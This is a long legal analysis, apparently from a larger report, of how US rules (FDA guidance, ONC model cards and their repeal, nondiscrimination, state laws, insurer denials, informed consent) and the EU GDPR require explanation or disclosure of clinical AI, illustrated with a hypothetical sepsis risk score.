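The FDA went into more detail in a January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which recommends what manufacturers should submit for review. *FDA Issues Draft Lifecycle Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists its main parts, including risk assessment, data management, a description of the model and its development, validation, the user interface and labeling, and a public summary of the submission. In *FDA releases draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig highlights the advice that labeling should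 be clear and user-friendly, and explain what the AI does, its limits and how to use it. For the sepsis score, this could mean telling the nurse that the software has missed cases in patients on certain drugs, but it would not mean showing how the trees combine lactate and heart rate.

The draft has no force yet, and the FDA has marked it "Not for implementation." The agency had put the final version on its fiscal 2026 B-list of documents it will publish if resources permit. In October 2026 it made the guidance one of its top priorities for the next 12 months, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

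Hospitals and researchers outside the FDA depend largely on the public summaries of its decisions, and these have disclosed little. *Evaluating Transparency in AI/ML Model Characteristics for FDA-Reviewed Medical Devices*, a 2025 study in npj Digital Medicine, scored the summaries of 1,012 devices out of 17 for the characteristics they reported. The average score was 3.3, and scores rose by only 0.88 points after the FDA and its partners published good-practice guidelines in 2021. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no measure of performance. The FDA's reviewers may have seen much more than the summaries disclose.

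### Opaque if reviewed, checkable if not

A manufacturer can therefore sell a model whose output nobody can explain if the FDA has reviewed it, but a developer who wants to skip review must let professionals check the basis of the advice. As a result, a nurse with minutes to act on a sepsis alert may see less of its basis than a kidney specialist with a week to choose a treatment sees for a recommendation.

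The rules can be understood as dividing the checking between clinicians and the FDA. A kidney specialist can compare a suggestion with the guideline, so Congress left that check to the specialist. For software used by a nurse who has no time to make that comparison, the FDA examines the evidence in advance.

*Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* describes how the FDA cleared the Apple Watch in 2018 to detect irregular heart rhythms. Some people feared that the agency would have to reverse-engineer the watch. Instead, Apple supplied large clinical studies, descriptions of its datasets and results for different demographic groups, which the FDA could assess without tracing the algorithm.

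NarxCare, a product that generates proprietary scores of patients' opioid risk, has not gone through premarket review. According to the same paper, clinicians may be unable to review the basis of its scores, and there are growing reports of patients who could not get pain treatment because of them. If clinicians cannot review the basis, the product would seem to fail Criterion 4 and need FDA oversight. Because developers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies, a product can reach patients without being checked by either the FDA or the clinician.

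Models that hospitals build for their own use pose a similar problem. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Gottlieb wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centers develop and use. He thinks the law should neither treat them as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

Generative AI makes the division even harder to apply, because a language model can produce a fluent rationale for almost anything. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, a paper on liability for misdiagnosis, argues that such models fail the independent-review test. It says that their explanations are further outputs rather than a record of how they reached the recommendation, and that their citations may be invented or may not support the claim. The first objection sets a higher standard than the FDA, which accepts a summary of the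 method. The second is harder to answer, because a doctor who receives a real guideline with a false account of its contents has a basis to review but will find the error only by reading the guideline.

If these tools fail Criterion 4, they must be regulated as devices, but MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA (2026) asked in an August discussion paper how it should assess the risks of such devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. It plans to draft guidance on generative AI during fiscal 2027.

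## What else must be disclosed about clinical AI in the United States?

Since January 2025, makers of certified health-record software that includes a predictive tool have had to offer users a standard set of facts about the tool, often called a model card. This duty is separate from device law, and the federal government has repealed it with effect from 28 December 2026. Other disclosure duties come from a federal rule against discrimination, some state laws, the rules for insurers that refuse to pay, and the law of informed consent.

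### The model-card rule

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, runs the certification program. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. ONC (2025) cites a 2021 survey in which 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians reported having a certified system. A condition of certification therefore affects nearly every American hospital.

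ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), a rule known as HTI-1, created the model-card duty, and ONC (2023) gave 1 January 2025 as the starting date. The rule covered software that uses relationships found in training data to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Both versions of the sepsis score would fit this definition if the developers had worked out the points from past admissions, but a points table that a committee of doctors drew up from experience would not. Coverage depended on how the developers had made the model, regardless of whether anyone could follow the result.

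The facts on the card are called source attributes. Akin's *ONC Steps Into AI Regulation* (2024) counts 31 of them in nine categories. The examples below are invented for the sepsis score.

| Category | Attributes | What the vendor might disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who built the score, who paid for the work, and that the output is a percentage risk |
| Purpose | 4 | It is for nurses and doctors treating adults on general wards, and it informs their decisions |
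| Uses to avoid | 2 | It is unreliable in patients who take drugs that slow the heart |
| Development and inputs | 4 | The training records came from three city hospitals and excluded transplant patients |
| Fairness in development | 2 | How the developers looked for bias and what they did about it |
| External validation | 4 | A university tested the score on patients from two other hospitals |
| Measured performance | 5 | It caught 70% of sepsis cases in the developers' own data and 58% elsewhere |
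| Ongoing monitoring | 4 | The vendor rechecks accuracy twice a year, including on the hospital's own patients |
| Updates | 2 | The vendor retrains the score every year |

None of the 31 attributes covered how the model worked internally or why it produced a particular output for one patient. The attribute on inputs mainly concerned whether the model used facts such as race, sex, age or social circumstances, so a vendor could probably complete the card without mentioning lactate. According to Mintz, the aim was to let users judge whether a tool was fair, valid, effective and safe.

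According to Hooper Lundy, a health-care law firm, HTI-1 set no performance thresholds and did not cover tools that the vendor's clients built themselves. A vendor that had never tested its score at another hospital could still comply by marking external validation as unavailable, though a hospital that read the card would at least learn that nobody had done the test.

Vendors also had to apply risk management to every predictive tool they supplied and publish a summary of how they did it. The analysis had to cover eight characteristics, including validity, fairness, safety and intelligibility. The intelligibility item was the closest the program came to requiring that users understand a model's output, but vendors only had to analyze and reduce the risk of misunderstanding, which they could do by training nurses or rewording an alert.

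### Why ONC withdrew it

ONC published the repeal, known as HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. According to GAO, it takes effect on 28 December, apart from a few provisions that start on 1 January 2027. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents the whole rule as a way to reduce burden and support innovation. According to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026), HTI-5 deletes the source attributes, the risk-management duty and the continuing duty to keep both up to date. Vendors remain bound by all three until 28 December.

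ONC had proposed the change in December 2025. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports two reasons for the proposal: nobody had shown that the cards were useful in care, and the White House wanted less regulation of AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the final rule, reports the reasons ONC gave later: clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. ONC also said that the requirements affected relatively few developers, according to Gayed's investment newsletter *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (2026).

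HHS expects HTI-5 to produce savings with a present value of $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year. The estimate covers the whole rule, which removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven others, so it does not show what the model cards cost.

A large majority of those who commented on the model cards opposed removing them. Some argued that ONC was focusing on the wrong readers, because the cards were mainly for the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software. Nonalgorithmic recounts that ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but removed the requirement anyway. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels in a letter to ONC about the proposal. The comparison supports the commenters' argument, since people who buy food for others can use a label even if those who eat the food never read it.

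The commenters seem to have the stronger argument here. A nurse responding to a sepsis alert does not need to know the funding source or the update schedule, so it is unsurprising that few clinicians looked. Their habits are weak evidence of whether a purchasing committee used the same facts six months earlier. The cards had also been compulsory for less than two years, which gave hospitals little time to build them into their buying procedures. However, supporters do not appear to have shown that the cards improved outcomes for patients.

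By contrast, ONC kept all 13 privacy and security criteria it had proposed removing, after most commenters objected. According to Gayed, small and rural providers were especially worried because they had little bargaining power to get the same features written into contracts. Gayed defends the different treatment, reasoning that buyers cannot easily verify security themselves, while the way a vendor explains its AI is a design choice that can be left to the market. But a rural hospital cannot easily verify where a vendor's training data came from either, and it will have just as little bargaining power when it asks for that information.

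Vendors were generally pleased with HTI-5. The EHR Association (2026) said several of the changes would benefit developers and providers, though its first statement did not mention model cards.

Hospitals can still obtain the same information by contract. Nonalgorithmic advises them to require the 31 attributes in purchase agreements and again with every model update, monitor performance themselves, and record which alerts clinicians override. Decision-support software can stay outside FDA device review only if professionals can check the basis of its recommendations, although this condition, unlike the model-card rule, has no fixed list of facts. The essay says that many tools fall outside this review, but it slightly overstates the result when it calls the nondiscrimination rule the only federal minimum standard for them.

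### The nondiscrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, including most hospitals and many insurers. A 2024 HHS regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, applies this ban to any tool that supports clinical decisions, from neural networks to paper flowcharts, so coverage does not depend on whether a tool counts as AI.

The rule bars hospitals from discriminating through their use of such tools on the basis of race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. Since May 2025, hospitals must also make reasonable, continuing efforts to find tools that use any of these traits as an input, and reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one they find.

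One well-known formula estimated kidney function from a blood test and raised the result for Black patients. A higher estimate suggests healthier kidneys, so the adjustment could delay a Black patient's referral for a transplant. A hospital that finds such a formula in its software might switch to a version that does not use race.

The sepsis score uses lactate, heart rate and temperature, so a search for tools that use protected traits would not identify it. If the vendor added age, the hospital would have to consider whether the score led to unfair treatment of older patients. The general ban would apply to the hospital's use of the score in either case. The hospital could meet these duties by comparing missed cases and false alarms across groups, without knowing how the trees produced any individual result. It does not have to tell patients what it found.

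HTI-5 makes it harder for hospitals to check whether a model's inputs include protected traits, because it repeals the model cards, the standard place to find out if a tool used race, sex or age. When HHS issued the nondiscrimination rule, it said it would judge whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable partly by what product information the developer had provided. A hospital that receives less information may therefore be expected to do less, even though HHS gave the nondiscrimination rule as one reason for repealing the cards.

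In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulation that dealt with gender identity. The ruling left the duties concerning race, age and disability in place, and in November 2026 Nonalgorithmic still treated the nondiscrimination rule as in force.

### State laws on AI in care

Several states require more disclosure to patients about AI than the federal government does. Their laws mostly require that patients be told when a provider has used it.

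Texas has the broadest disclosure duty. Under a 2025 law, SB 1188, practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including recommendations based on a patient's record, must tell their patients and must review the records that the AI creates. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, also requires providers to disclose the use of AI in health care by the date of the service or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible. For example, a hospital could meet both disclosure duties by telling a sepsis patient that software had helped to identify the infection. It would not have to explain that lactate contributed most to the software's score, or that the score misses three cases in ten.

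California's AB 3030 is narrower, applying only when a clinic or hospital uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information. The message must say that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. No notice is needed if a licensed professional reads and reviews the message first. The law wouldn't cover the sepsis score, which doesn't communicate with patients. A second California law, AB 489, prohibits AI products from suggesting that a licensed health professional is giving the advice.

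Colorado's AI act of 2024, SB 24-205, came closest to a general American right to an explanation. As enacted, it covered AI that was a substantial factor in important decisions, including those about health care and insurance. A person who received an adverse decision would get a statement of the principal reasons, including how and how much the AI contributed and what kinds of data it used. They could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. But the act exempted recommendations from providers covered by HIPAA if a health professional had to act on them and the system was not otherwise high-risk. A sepsis alert that a nurse must act on could well have been exempt.

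In August 2025 the Colorado legislature postponed the start of its 2024 AI act from February to 30 June 2026, to allow time to rewrite it. The 2024 text therefore shows what its sponsors wanted, but it is a less reliable guide to what a Colorado hospital must now do.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order criticized Colorado's act by name. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, however. State laws stay in force unless Congress overrides them or a court finds that they conflict with existing federal law or the Constitution, so a vendor that sells the same sepsis score in Houston and Los Angeles has to plan for different disclosures in each city.

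### Reasons for a denial of coverage

American patients have their clearest right to an explanation when an insurer refuses to pay. The insurer's duty to give reasons is older than current AI tools and applies whether or not the insurer used software.

Suppose the sepsis patient survives but is too weak to go home and moves to a nursing facility for rehabilitation. The insurer's software uses the records of similar patients to predict that recovery will take 14 days. On day 15, the insurer stops paying.

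If the patient has coverage through a private employer, a federal regulation under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) requires the denial notice to give the specific reasons for the denial, cite the plan terms it was based on and explain how to appeal. If the plan relied on an internal rule, guideline or protocol, the notice must include it or offer a free copy. If the plan denied care as medically unnecessary, the notice must explain the clinical judgment by applying the plan's terms to the patient's circumstances, or offer that explanation free on request.

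A notice that said "our system estimates a 14-day recovery" would not meet this standard. The insurer would have to write something like "Your plan covers a nursing facility while you need daily skilled therapy, and your therapist's notes show that you can now walk and dress without help." The patient could compare that with the plan and the notes, and the patient's doctor could reply that the notes described one unusually good day. This kind of explanation, an outcome justification, gives the patient something to contest but doesn't explain how the software arrived at 14 days.

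It is less certain whether the patient could also obtain the model. The insurer would probably have to hand over a points table that it used to set lengths of stay, because such a table looks like an internal guideline. The insurer could argue that several hundred averaged trees are not a guideline, or that its reviewer relied on the therapist's notes and not the prediction.

Medicare Advantage plans, private insurance plans funded largely by Medicare, face a more direct limit on algorithms. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) requires them to decide medical necessity from the individual patient's condition, history and doctors' recommendations. In February 2024, CMS told the plans that an algorithm could help with a decision, but that a prediction from a larger dataset could not by itself justify ending a patient's stay. Before a plan issues a denial based on medical necessity,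 a physician or another suitable health professional must review it. Since January 2026, CMS has also required these plans and several other kinds of insurer to give the doctor a specific reason when they refuse prior authorization (approval required before treatment) for anything other than drugs.

Some states explicitly restrict automated denials. California's SB 1120 allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Any AI an insurer uses in the process must consider the patient's own history and must not rely solely on group data, and state regulators may inspect it. Texas's SB 815 forbids firms that review claims from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part, but allows one for administrative support. ERISA generally prevents states from applying such insurance laws to employers that pay their workers'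 medical claims themselves, so many workers have only the federal protections.

Even when a person must sign each decision, a reviewer with a hundred files a day could accept each prediction and then look in the chart for a reason to support it. The denial letter might be specific, accurate and easy to understand but omit the actual reason for the denial. Patients make a similar allegation in a class action against UnitedHealth over nH Predict, software that estimates how long people need care after leaving the hospital. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the claims but let the contract claims continue, partly because the plan documents stated that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

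A Medicare pilot gives some idea of how much human review can change the outcome. WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) began in six states in January 2026. Private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should approve certain services in advance, but a human clinician has to make any refusal. Nonalgorithmic summarizes government records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and clinicians approved more than half of the rest, bringing the total to 84%.

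These figures suggest that more than twice as many patients would have received a refusal if Medicare had treated the software's result as final. They do not prove that the software was wrong 22 times. If its makers designed it to approve simple requests and pass doubtful ones to a clinician, many later approvals are to be expected. The companies earn part of their pay from the savings on denied services, so they have a reason to keep the second figure low. In the first three months, CMS also sent compliance demands to four of the six companies, without announcing it, over problems that included late decisions and apparently mistaken denials.

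American law probably requires more of insurers than of clinical software because a denial is a formal decision that the patient can appeal, and an appeal is of little use if the patient doesn't know the reasons for the denial. When a sepsis score stays at 40% and triggers no alert, there is no formal denial and the patient receives no letter, even though the missed alert may do more harm than an unpaid bill.

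### Whether a doctor must tell the patient

Informed consent is the remaining way a patient might learn about a model. Before treatment, a doctor must tell the patient about the important risks, benefits and alternatives, and a patient who was not told can sue. State courts and legislatures largely set these rules. Many states follow *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 decision about a young man who became paralyzed after back surgery. His surgeon had not told him that the operation carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. The court held that doctors must disclose what a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant when deciding on treatment.

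Rodriguez (2026), in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, argues that AI's part in a diagnosis can meet that test. The note begins with a patient whose trusted doctor says that an MRI scan shows no tumor. Weeks later the patient, who had agreed to rely on the doctor's reasoning, learns that an algorithm had ruled out the cancer.

Courts already treat it as relevant to consent when a different surgeon operates, a trainee takes part, or a hospital sends a scan elsewhere for interpretation. In each case the patient may care who made the judgment, apart from any difference in physical risk. Rodriguez concludes that judgment by a machine is a material fact for the same reason. Radiology is the main example because its software sorts the list of scans, marks suspected abnormalities and shapes the radiologist's first impression before the patient hears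 anything.

Rodriguez's proposed rule would require doctors to acknowledge AI when it plays a meaningful part in diagnosis or treatment, rather than serving as a background tool. They would not have to explain the technology, let the patient veto it or offer care without it. A radiologist could comply by saying, "A computer program also read your scan, and its result influenced my conclusion." Doctors could say this as easily about a black box as about a points table, so the rule would be far easier to carry out than a duty to explain the output. Rodriguez suggests introducing it through professional guidance, hospital policy, product labeling and decision aids for patients.

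There are good arguments against requiring doctors to disclose AI use. About half the states measure disclosure by what a reasonable doctor would say, and in those states a patient could not win on the *Canterbury* test alone. If most radiologists don't tell patients about AI, the professional norm is not to disclose it.

Even in a *Canterbury* state, the patient has to prove that a reasonable person who knew the missing information would have refused the treatment and thereby avoided the injury. Someone with symptoms of sepsis would almost certainly have accepted antibiotics even after learning that software had raised the alarm. A doctor may also treat without consent in an emergency if the patient cannot give it. A patient whose tumor was missed would more naturally sue for negligent diagnosis than for lack of informed consent, because the complaint is that nobody proposed treatment.

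Doctors also rely on many things they don't mention, such as textbooks, laboratory analyzers and conversations with colleagues. I. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor whose work Rodriguez cites, argued in a 2020 article in the Georgetown Law Journal that existing doctrine would generally not make doctors liable for failing to tell patients that AI contributed to a recommendation. He allowed for possible exceptions, such as when the patient asks, the system is especially opaque or has an outsized role in the decision, or the hospital uses it to save money. The first exception is the easiest to accept, because a doctor who falsely denies using AI when asked misleads the patient.

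It is unclear whether a program that moves a scan to the top of a radiologist's list counts as meaningfully participating, since it may save a life without affecting how the radiologist interprets the scan. If hospitals respond to this uncertainty by adding a sentence about AI to every admission form, patients will sign it along with everything else. A disclosure that omits a tool's accuracy may also alarm patients about a tool that performs well or reassure them about one that doesn't.

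The analogy with substitute surgeons is stronger for software that works largely alone than for software that a doctor checks. If no radiologist examined a patient's scan, the patient did not get what they reasonably expected, and a court could accept that without ruling on explainability. When a sepsis alert prompts a nurse to examine the patient and a doctor to order tests, the patient still gets the human judgment they expected. Texas has avoided these questions with a statute that requires disclosure, so a patient there does not have to prove that the information would have changed their mind.

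## Does the GDPR give patients a right to an explanation?

The GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. Scholars argued for years about whether it did, until the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, confirmed the right in February 2025 in a case about a mobile phone contract. The right covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement that have legal or similarly significant effects, so it may not apply when software only advises a nurse or doctor. Where it applies, a hospital must produce an explanation even if its software never saved one, which HIPAA does not require.

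### What the GDPR provides

The word "explanation" appears only in a recital. The articles, which the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) reproduces, use other terms.

| Provision | What it requires of the controller | When | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g) | To tell people that it makes automated decisions, and give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the significance and expected consequences for them | Around the time it obtains the data, without a request | Yes |
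| Article 15(1)(h) | To give the same information | When the person asks | Yes |
| Article 12(1) | To give all this in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, in plain language | Always | Yes |
| Article 22(3) | To let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision | After the decision | Yes |
| Recital 71 | To offer these safeguards and also "an explanation of the decision reached" | After the decision | No |

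Article 22(3) applies when the decision rests on a contract or on the person's explicit consent. If national law authorizes the decision instead, that law must set its own safeguards.

Article 15 also entitles people to a copy of their personal data, whether or not a machine made the decision. The sepsis patient could therefore get the lactate, heart rate and temperature readings, and probably the 62% score, much as they could under HIPAA. The dispute was about whether the hospital also had to explain how the readings produced the score.

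### The dispute among scholars

In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) told machine-learning researchers that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision. They reasoned that people can give meaningful information about a model's logic only if they can put the trained model into words. In their view, an adequate explanation would at least show how the inputs relate to the predictions, for example which input matters most.

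They saw three obstacles: companies keep their methods secret, most people cannot read code, and machine learning does not work the way people reason. In their view, Article 13 partly removes the secrecy, and Article 12 is meant to address the lack of technical knowledge. The mismatch with human reasoning depends on which model the developer chooses. They described models that average many decision trees as a particular challenge, and one version of the sepsis score is such a model. Fines under the GDPR can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's global revenue, whichever is greater.

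In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi reached the opposite conclusion. They distinguished explaining how a system functions from explaining a specific decision. For the sepsis score, the hospital would explain the system by saying that it uses lactate, heart rate and temperature and raises an alert at 50%. It would explain the decision by saying that this patient's lactate of 4.2 contributed most to the score of 62%. Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR guaranteed only a right to information about the system, which they called a "right to be informed."

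Article 22(3) of the GDPR lists the safeguards people must have, and an explanation is not among them. Recital 71 does mention a right to an explanation, but the CJEU has held that a recital can help interpret a legal rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule."

The omission also looked deliberate. The European Parliament had proposed putting a right to an explanation in the binding article. The Council, which represents the member governments, wanted it in a recital, and the final text put it there.

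They argued that Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to give this information before making a decision, when there is nothing specific to explain yet. Article 15 uses the same words, and its reference to "envisaged" consequences also concerns the future. Most countries had read the similar right in the EU's 1995 data protection directive as covering only general information.

Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that this last point was uncertain. People can make a request under Article 15 after a decision, so the article's wording could support an explanation of that decision. They also accepted that courts might later add an explanation to the safeguards in Article 22.

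In *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, Selbst and Powles (2017) replied that both papers had paid too little attention to the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved." They argued that a right to this information was a right to an explanation, whatever it was called. They said the information had to be meaningful to the person receiving it, who presumably has no technical training, and useful enough for that person to contest the decision or work out whether they had a discrimination claim. They did not want the law to prescribe a method of explanation, because a fixed rule might exclude complex models that developers could usefully explain in some other way.

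They also criticized the distinction between systems and decisions. A trained model applies the same rules to everyone and generally gives the same output for the same inputs, so a complete explanation of the system, combined with the patient's data, also explains the decision. This clearly holds for a points table, but it helps less with the averaged trees, which the hospital may be able to explain only partially. "Lactate is the most influential input on average" could be true of the system without explaining the decision about a patient whose lactate was normal. Selbst and Powles would probably answer that such a statement isn't meaningful, since they thought even a full list of inputs without their weights was "not much of an explanation."

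Other scholars looked beyond whether the right existed. Malgieri and Comandé (2017), in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists*, argued for a right to "legibility" and noted that even the controller may be unable to understand some machine-learning systems. Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm*, thought a right to an explanation was unlikely to be a complete remedy, partly because the law left it unclear when the right applied. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter and Mittelstadt, with Chris Russell, proposed avoiding the technical difficulty by telling people what would have changed the result, without describing the model's internal logic.

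### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The case that largely settled the matter began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had automatically assessed her creditworthiness and found it insufficient.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B appealed, claiming that its method was a trade secret and that it had told her enough. It had given her a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. In 2019 a federal court ruled that this information did not let her understand how D&B had arrived at the score. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that ruling, decided that D&B had complied, although D&B had told her nothing more. CK then took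 the city to court.

The information she did have appeared to be wrong. It showed that her credit standing was very good, but the phone company had refused her because of D&B's assessment.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said that D&B should disclose the personal data it had used, its mathematical formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said D&B should also provide scores it had calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the information. The court then asked the CJEU what counts as meaningful information, whether CK had to be able to verify it, and what should happen if it included trade secrets or other people's data.

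The CJEU first compared translations of "meaningful." Some emphasize that the information should be useful or relevant, others that it should be important or easy to understand, and the court treated these meanings as complementary. It then considered why the right exists, concluding that people who do not understand the reasons for an automated decision cannot effectively contest it, so the right to contest would not fully protect them.

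On this basis, the court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result, rejecting the view that they could demand only general information about the system. The court used recital 71 to interpret the article, but the duty comes from the article itself, which is binding. Selbst and Powles had argued for a similar reading.

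The judgment also describes what the explanation must be like:

- It must set out the procedure and principles *actually applied* to the person's data. D&B could not describe a calculation with equal weights if the phone company had received a result calculated in another way.
- The person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used.
- It must be concise and intelligible. Sending someone a complex formula, such as an algorithm, is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step.
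- The controller cannot avoid the duty by pointing out that the process is complex.

The CJEU added that, for profiling like D&B's, the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation. The CJEU did not require this kind of explanation.

The court did not adopt the expert's list. It said that the right to check whether personal data are correct comes from the general right of access in the opening sentence of Article 15(1), not from the right to an explanation. The judgment also does not mention error rates. A patient could learn exactly why the score was 62% without learning that the software misses three cases in ten. Langenbucher and Bauer, in *The European Court of Justice strengthens consumer rights in credit scoring*, ask whether the ruling makes scoring more transparent. The missing error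 rates are a good reason to ask the same about medical software.

### Trade secrets

D&B's main defense had been trade secrecy. Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known or readily accessible in the trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A vendor's decision trees could easily meet this definition.

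The CJEU held that a controller who believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Trade secret concerns should not lead to a refusal of all information. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a law, because the interests must be weighed case by case and a country cannot decide the outcome in advance.

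The same procedure applies to other people's data. The court's expert had wanted D&B to provide comparable scores so that CK could test D&B's answer. In a hospital, the comparable scores would belong to other patients, and a judge could examine them without showing them to the patient who asked.

Trade secrecy will probably matter less often than vendors expect, because telling a patient "Your lactate counted most" reveals very little that a competitor could use. The practical difficulty is that the hospital, as controller, owes the explanation, but the vendor may be the only one with access to the model's decision trees. A hospital that bought the score without a right to obtain this information might be unable to answer the patient or give the authority the information it requests.

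### What this means for black-box models

The judgment does not ban black-box models or require interpretable ones, so a hospital may use the averaged trees if it can tell the patient in plain language which data affected the decision and how. This condition still limits the choice of model. SCL's *Automated decisions based on profiling*, an article for technology lawyers written before the judgment, explains that a controller cannot state the criteria for a decision without knowing them, so "to that extent" the algorithm must not be a black box.

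An interpretable model makes the duty easier to meet but does not meet it automatically. The sepsis points table is hardly a complex formula. It has only three lines, and a patient could follow it with a sentence or two of help. A published formula with 40 coefficients might be clear to a statistician but still not meet the duty, because a patient could not follow it. Publishing the code for several hundred trees would fail for the same reason.

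Companies may decide that a simpler model is less trouble. In 2026, SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, introduced a simplified score that it intends consumers to understand. PwC Legal's *Financial Services* links the reforms to concerns that grew after the CJEU's rulings on credit scoring.

### Two answers to the sepsis patient

Suppose a hospital lets the averaged trees decide, with nobody checking, which patients move to a high-dependency unit (a ward with closer monitoring), and that the right therefore applies. The patient with the 62% score asks why the hospital moved them. The hospital could reply:

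> Your risk of sepsis was 62%. A validated ensemble of 400 decision trees calculated this figure from your clinical parameters. The method is our supplier's trade secret, so we cannot tell you more.

This would not comply with the GDPR. The patient does not learn which measurements the software used, how they affected the result or what would have changed it. The hospital has also decided for itself that the trade secret prevails, which is a decision for the authority or a court. Attaching a file with all 400 trees would not help, because the patient could not understand it.

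A better answer would be:

> A computer program decided to move you to the high-dependency unit on Tuesday night so that staff could watch you more closely. It estimates the risk of sepsis from your blood lactate, heart rate and temperature, using patterns found in earlier patients' records. It moves anyone whose estimated risk is 50% or higher, and yours was 62%. Your lactate of 4.2 is high and raised your risk the most. Your heart rate of 118 also raised it, while your temperature of 38.1 °C made little difference. With a lactate of 1.5 and the same heart rate and temperature, your risk would have been about 30% and you would have stayed on your ward. If you think a measurement is wrong or disagree with the decision, you can tell us why and ask a doctor to review it.

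This answer probably complies. It names the data, describes the procedure, explains the result and gives the patient something to contest. If the laboratory had actually reported a lactate of 2.4, the patient could see that the mistake mattered. The hospital could get the 30% figure by running the model again with a lower lactate, without tracing the trees. The statement that lactate "counted most" is harder to support, because the hospital would need a separate method to estimate how much each input counted.

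A data protection authority might still want more. Selbst and Powles quote 2017 draft guidelines in which the EU's data protection authorities said that meaningful information would usually include where the data came from and why they were relevant. The hospital could add that the readings came from the patient's chart and explain why lactate matters in sepsis.

### How courts and authorities have applied the judgment

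On 11 March 2025, less than two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority explained it in a circular to the credit agencies' trade association (DSB, 2025). In August, the Federal Administrative Court applied the judgment in a ruling against KSV1870, a credit agency that had denied making automated decisions. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, the agency must explain the procedures and principles it actually applied.

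The Austrian authority has also applied the duty to inform people without a request. In a decision published by the privacy group noyb (2025), it found that a company had broken Article 14(2)(g) by calculating a "RiskIndicator" for someone and passing it on without giving that person meaningful information about the logic. A hospital whose software makes decisions of this kind could therefore break the law before any patient complains.

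PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR Austrian court rules* reports that Austria's Supreme Administrative Court held in June 2026 that the general economic statistics an agency feeds into a credit score are not, on their own, personal data. By analogy, the average lactate of earlier patients would not be this patient's personal data. The hospital might still have to mention the comparison with that average when it explains the logic.

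German courts have disagreed more. The administrative court in Wiesbaden ordered SCHUFA to explain a credit score, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. In January 2026 the higher regional court in Bamberg took a narrower view, finding in *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026) that merely producing or passing on a score is not an automated decision under Article 22.

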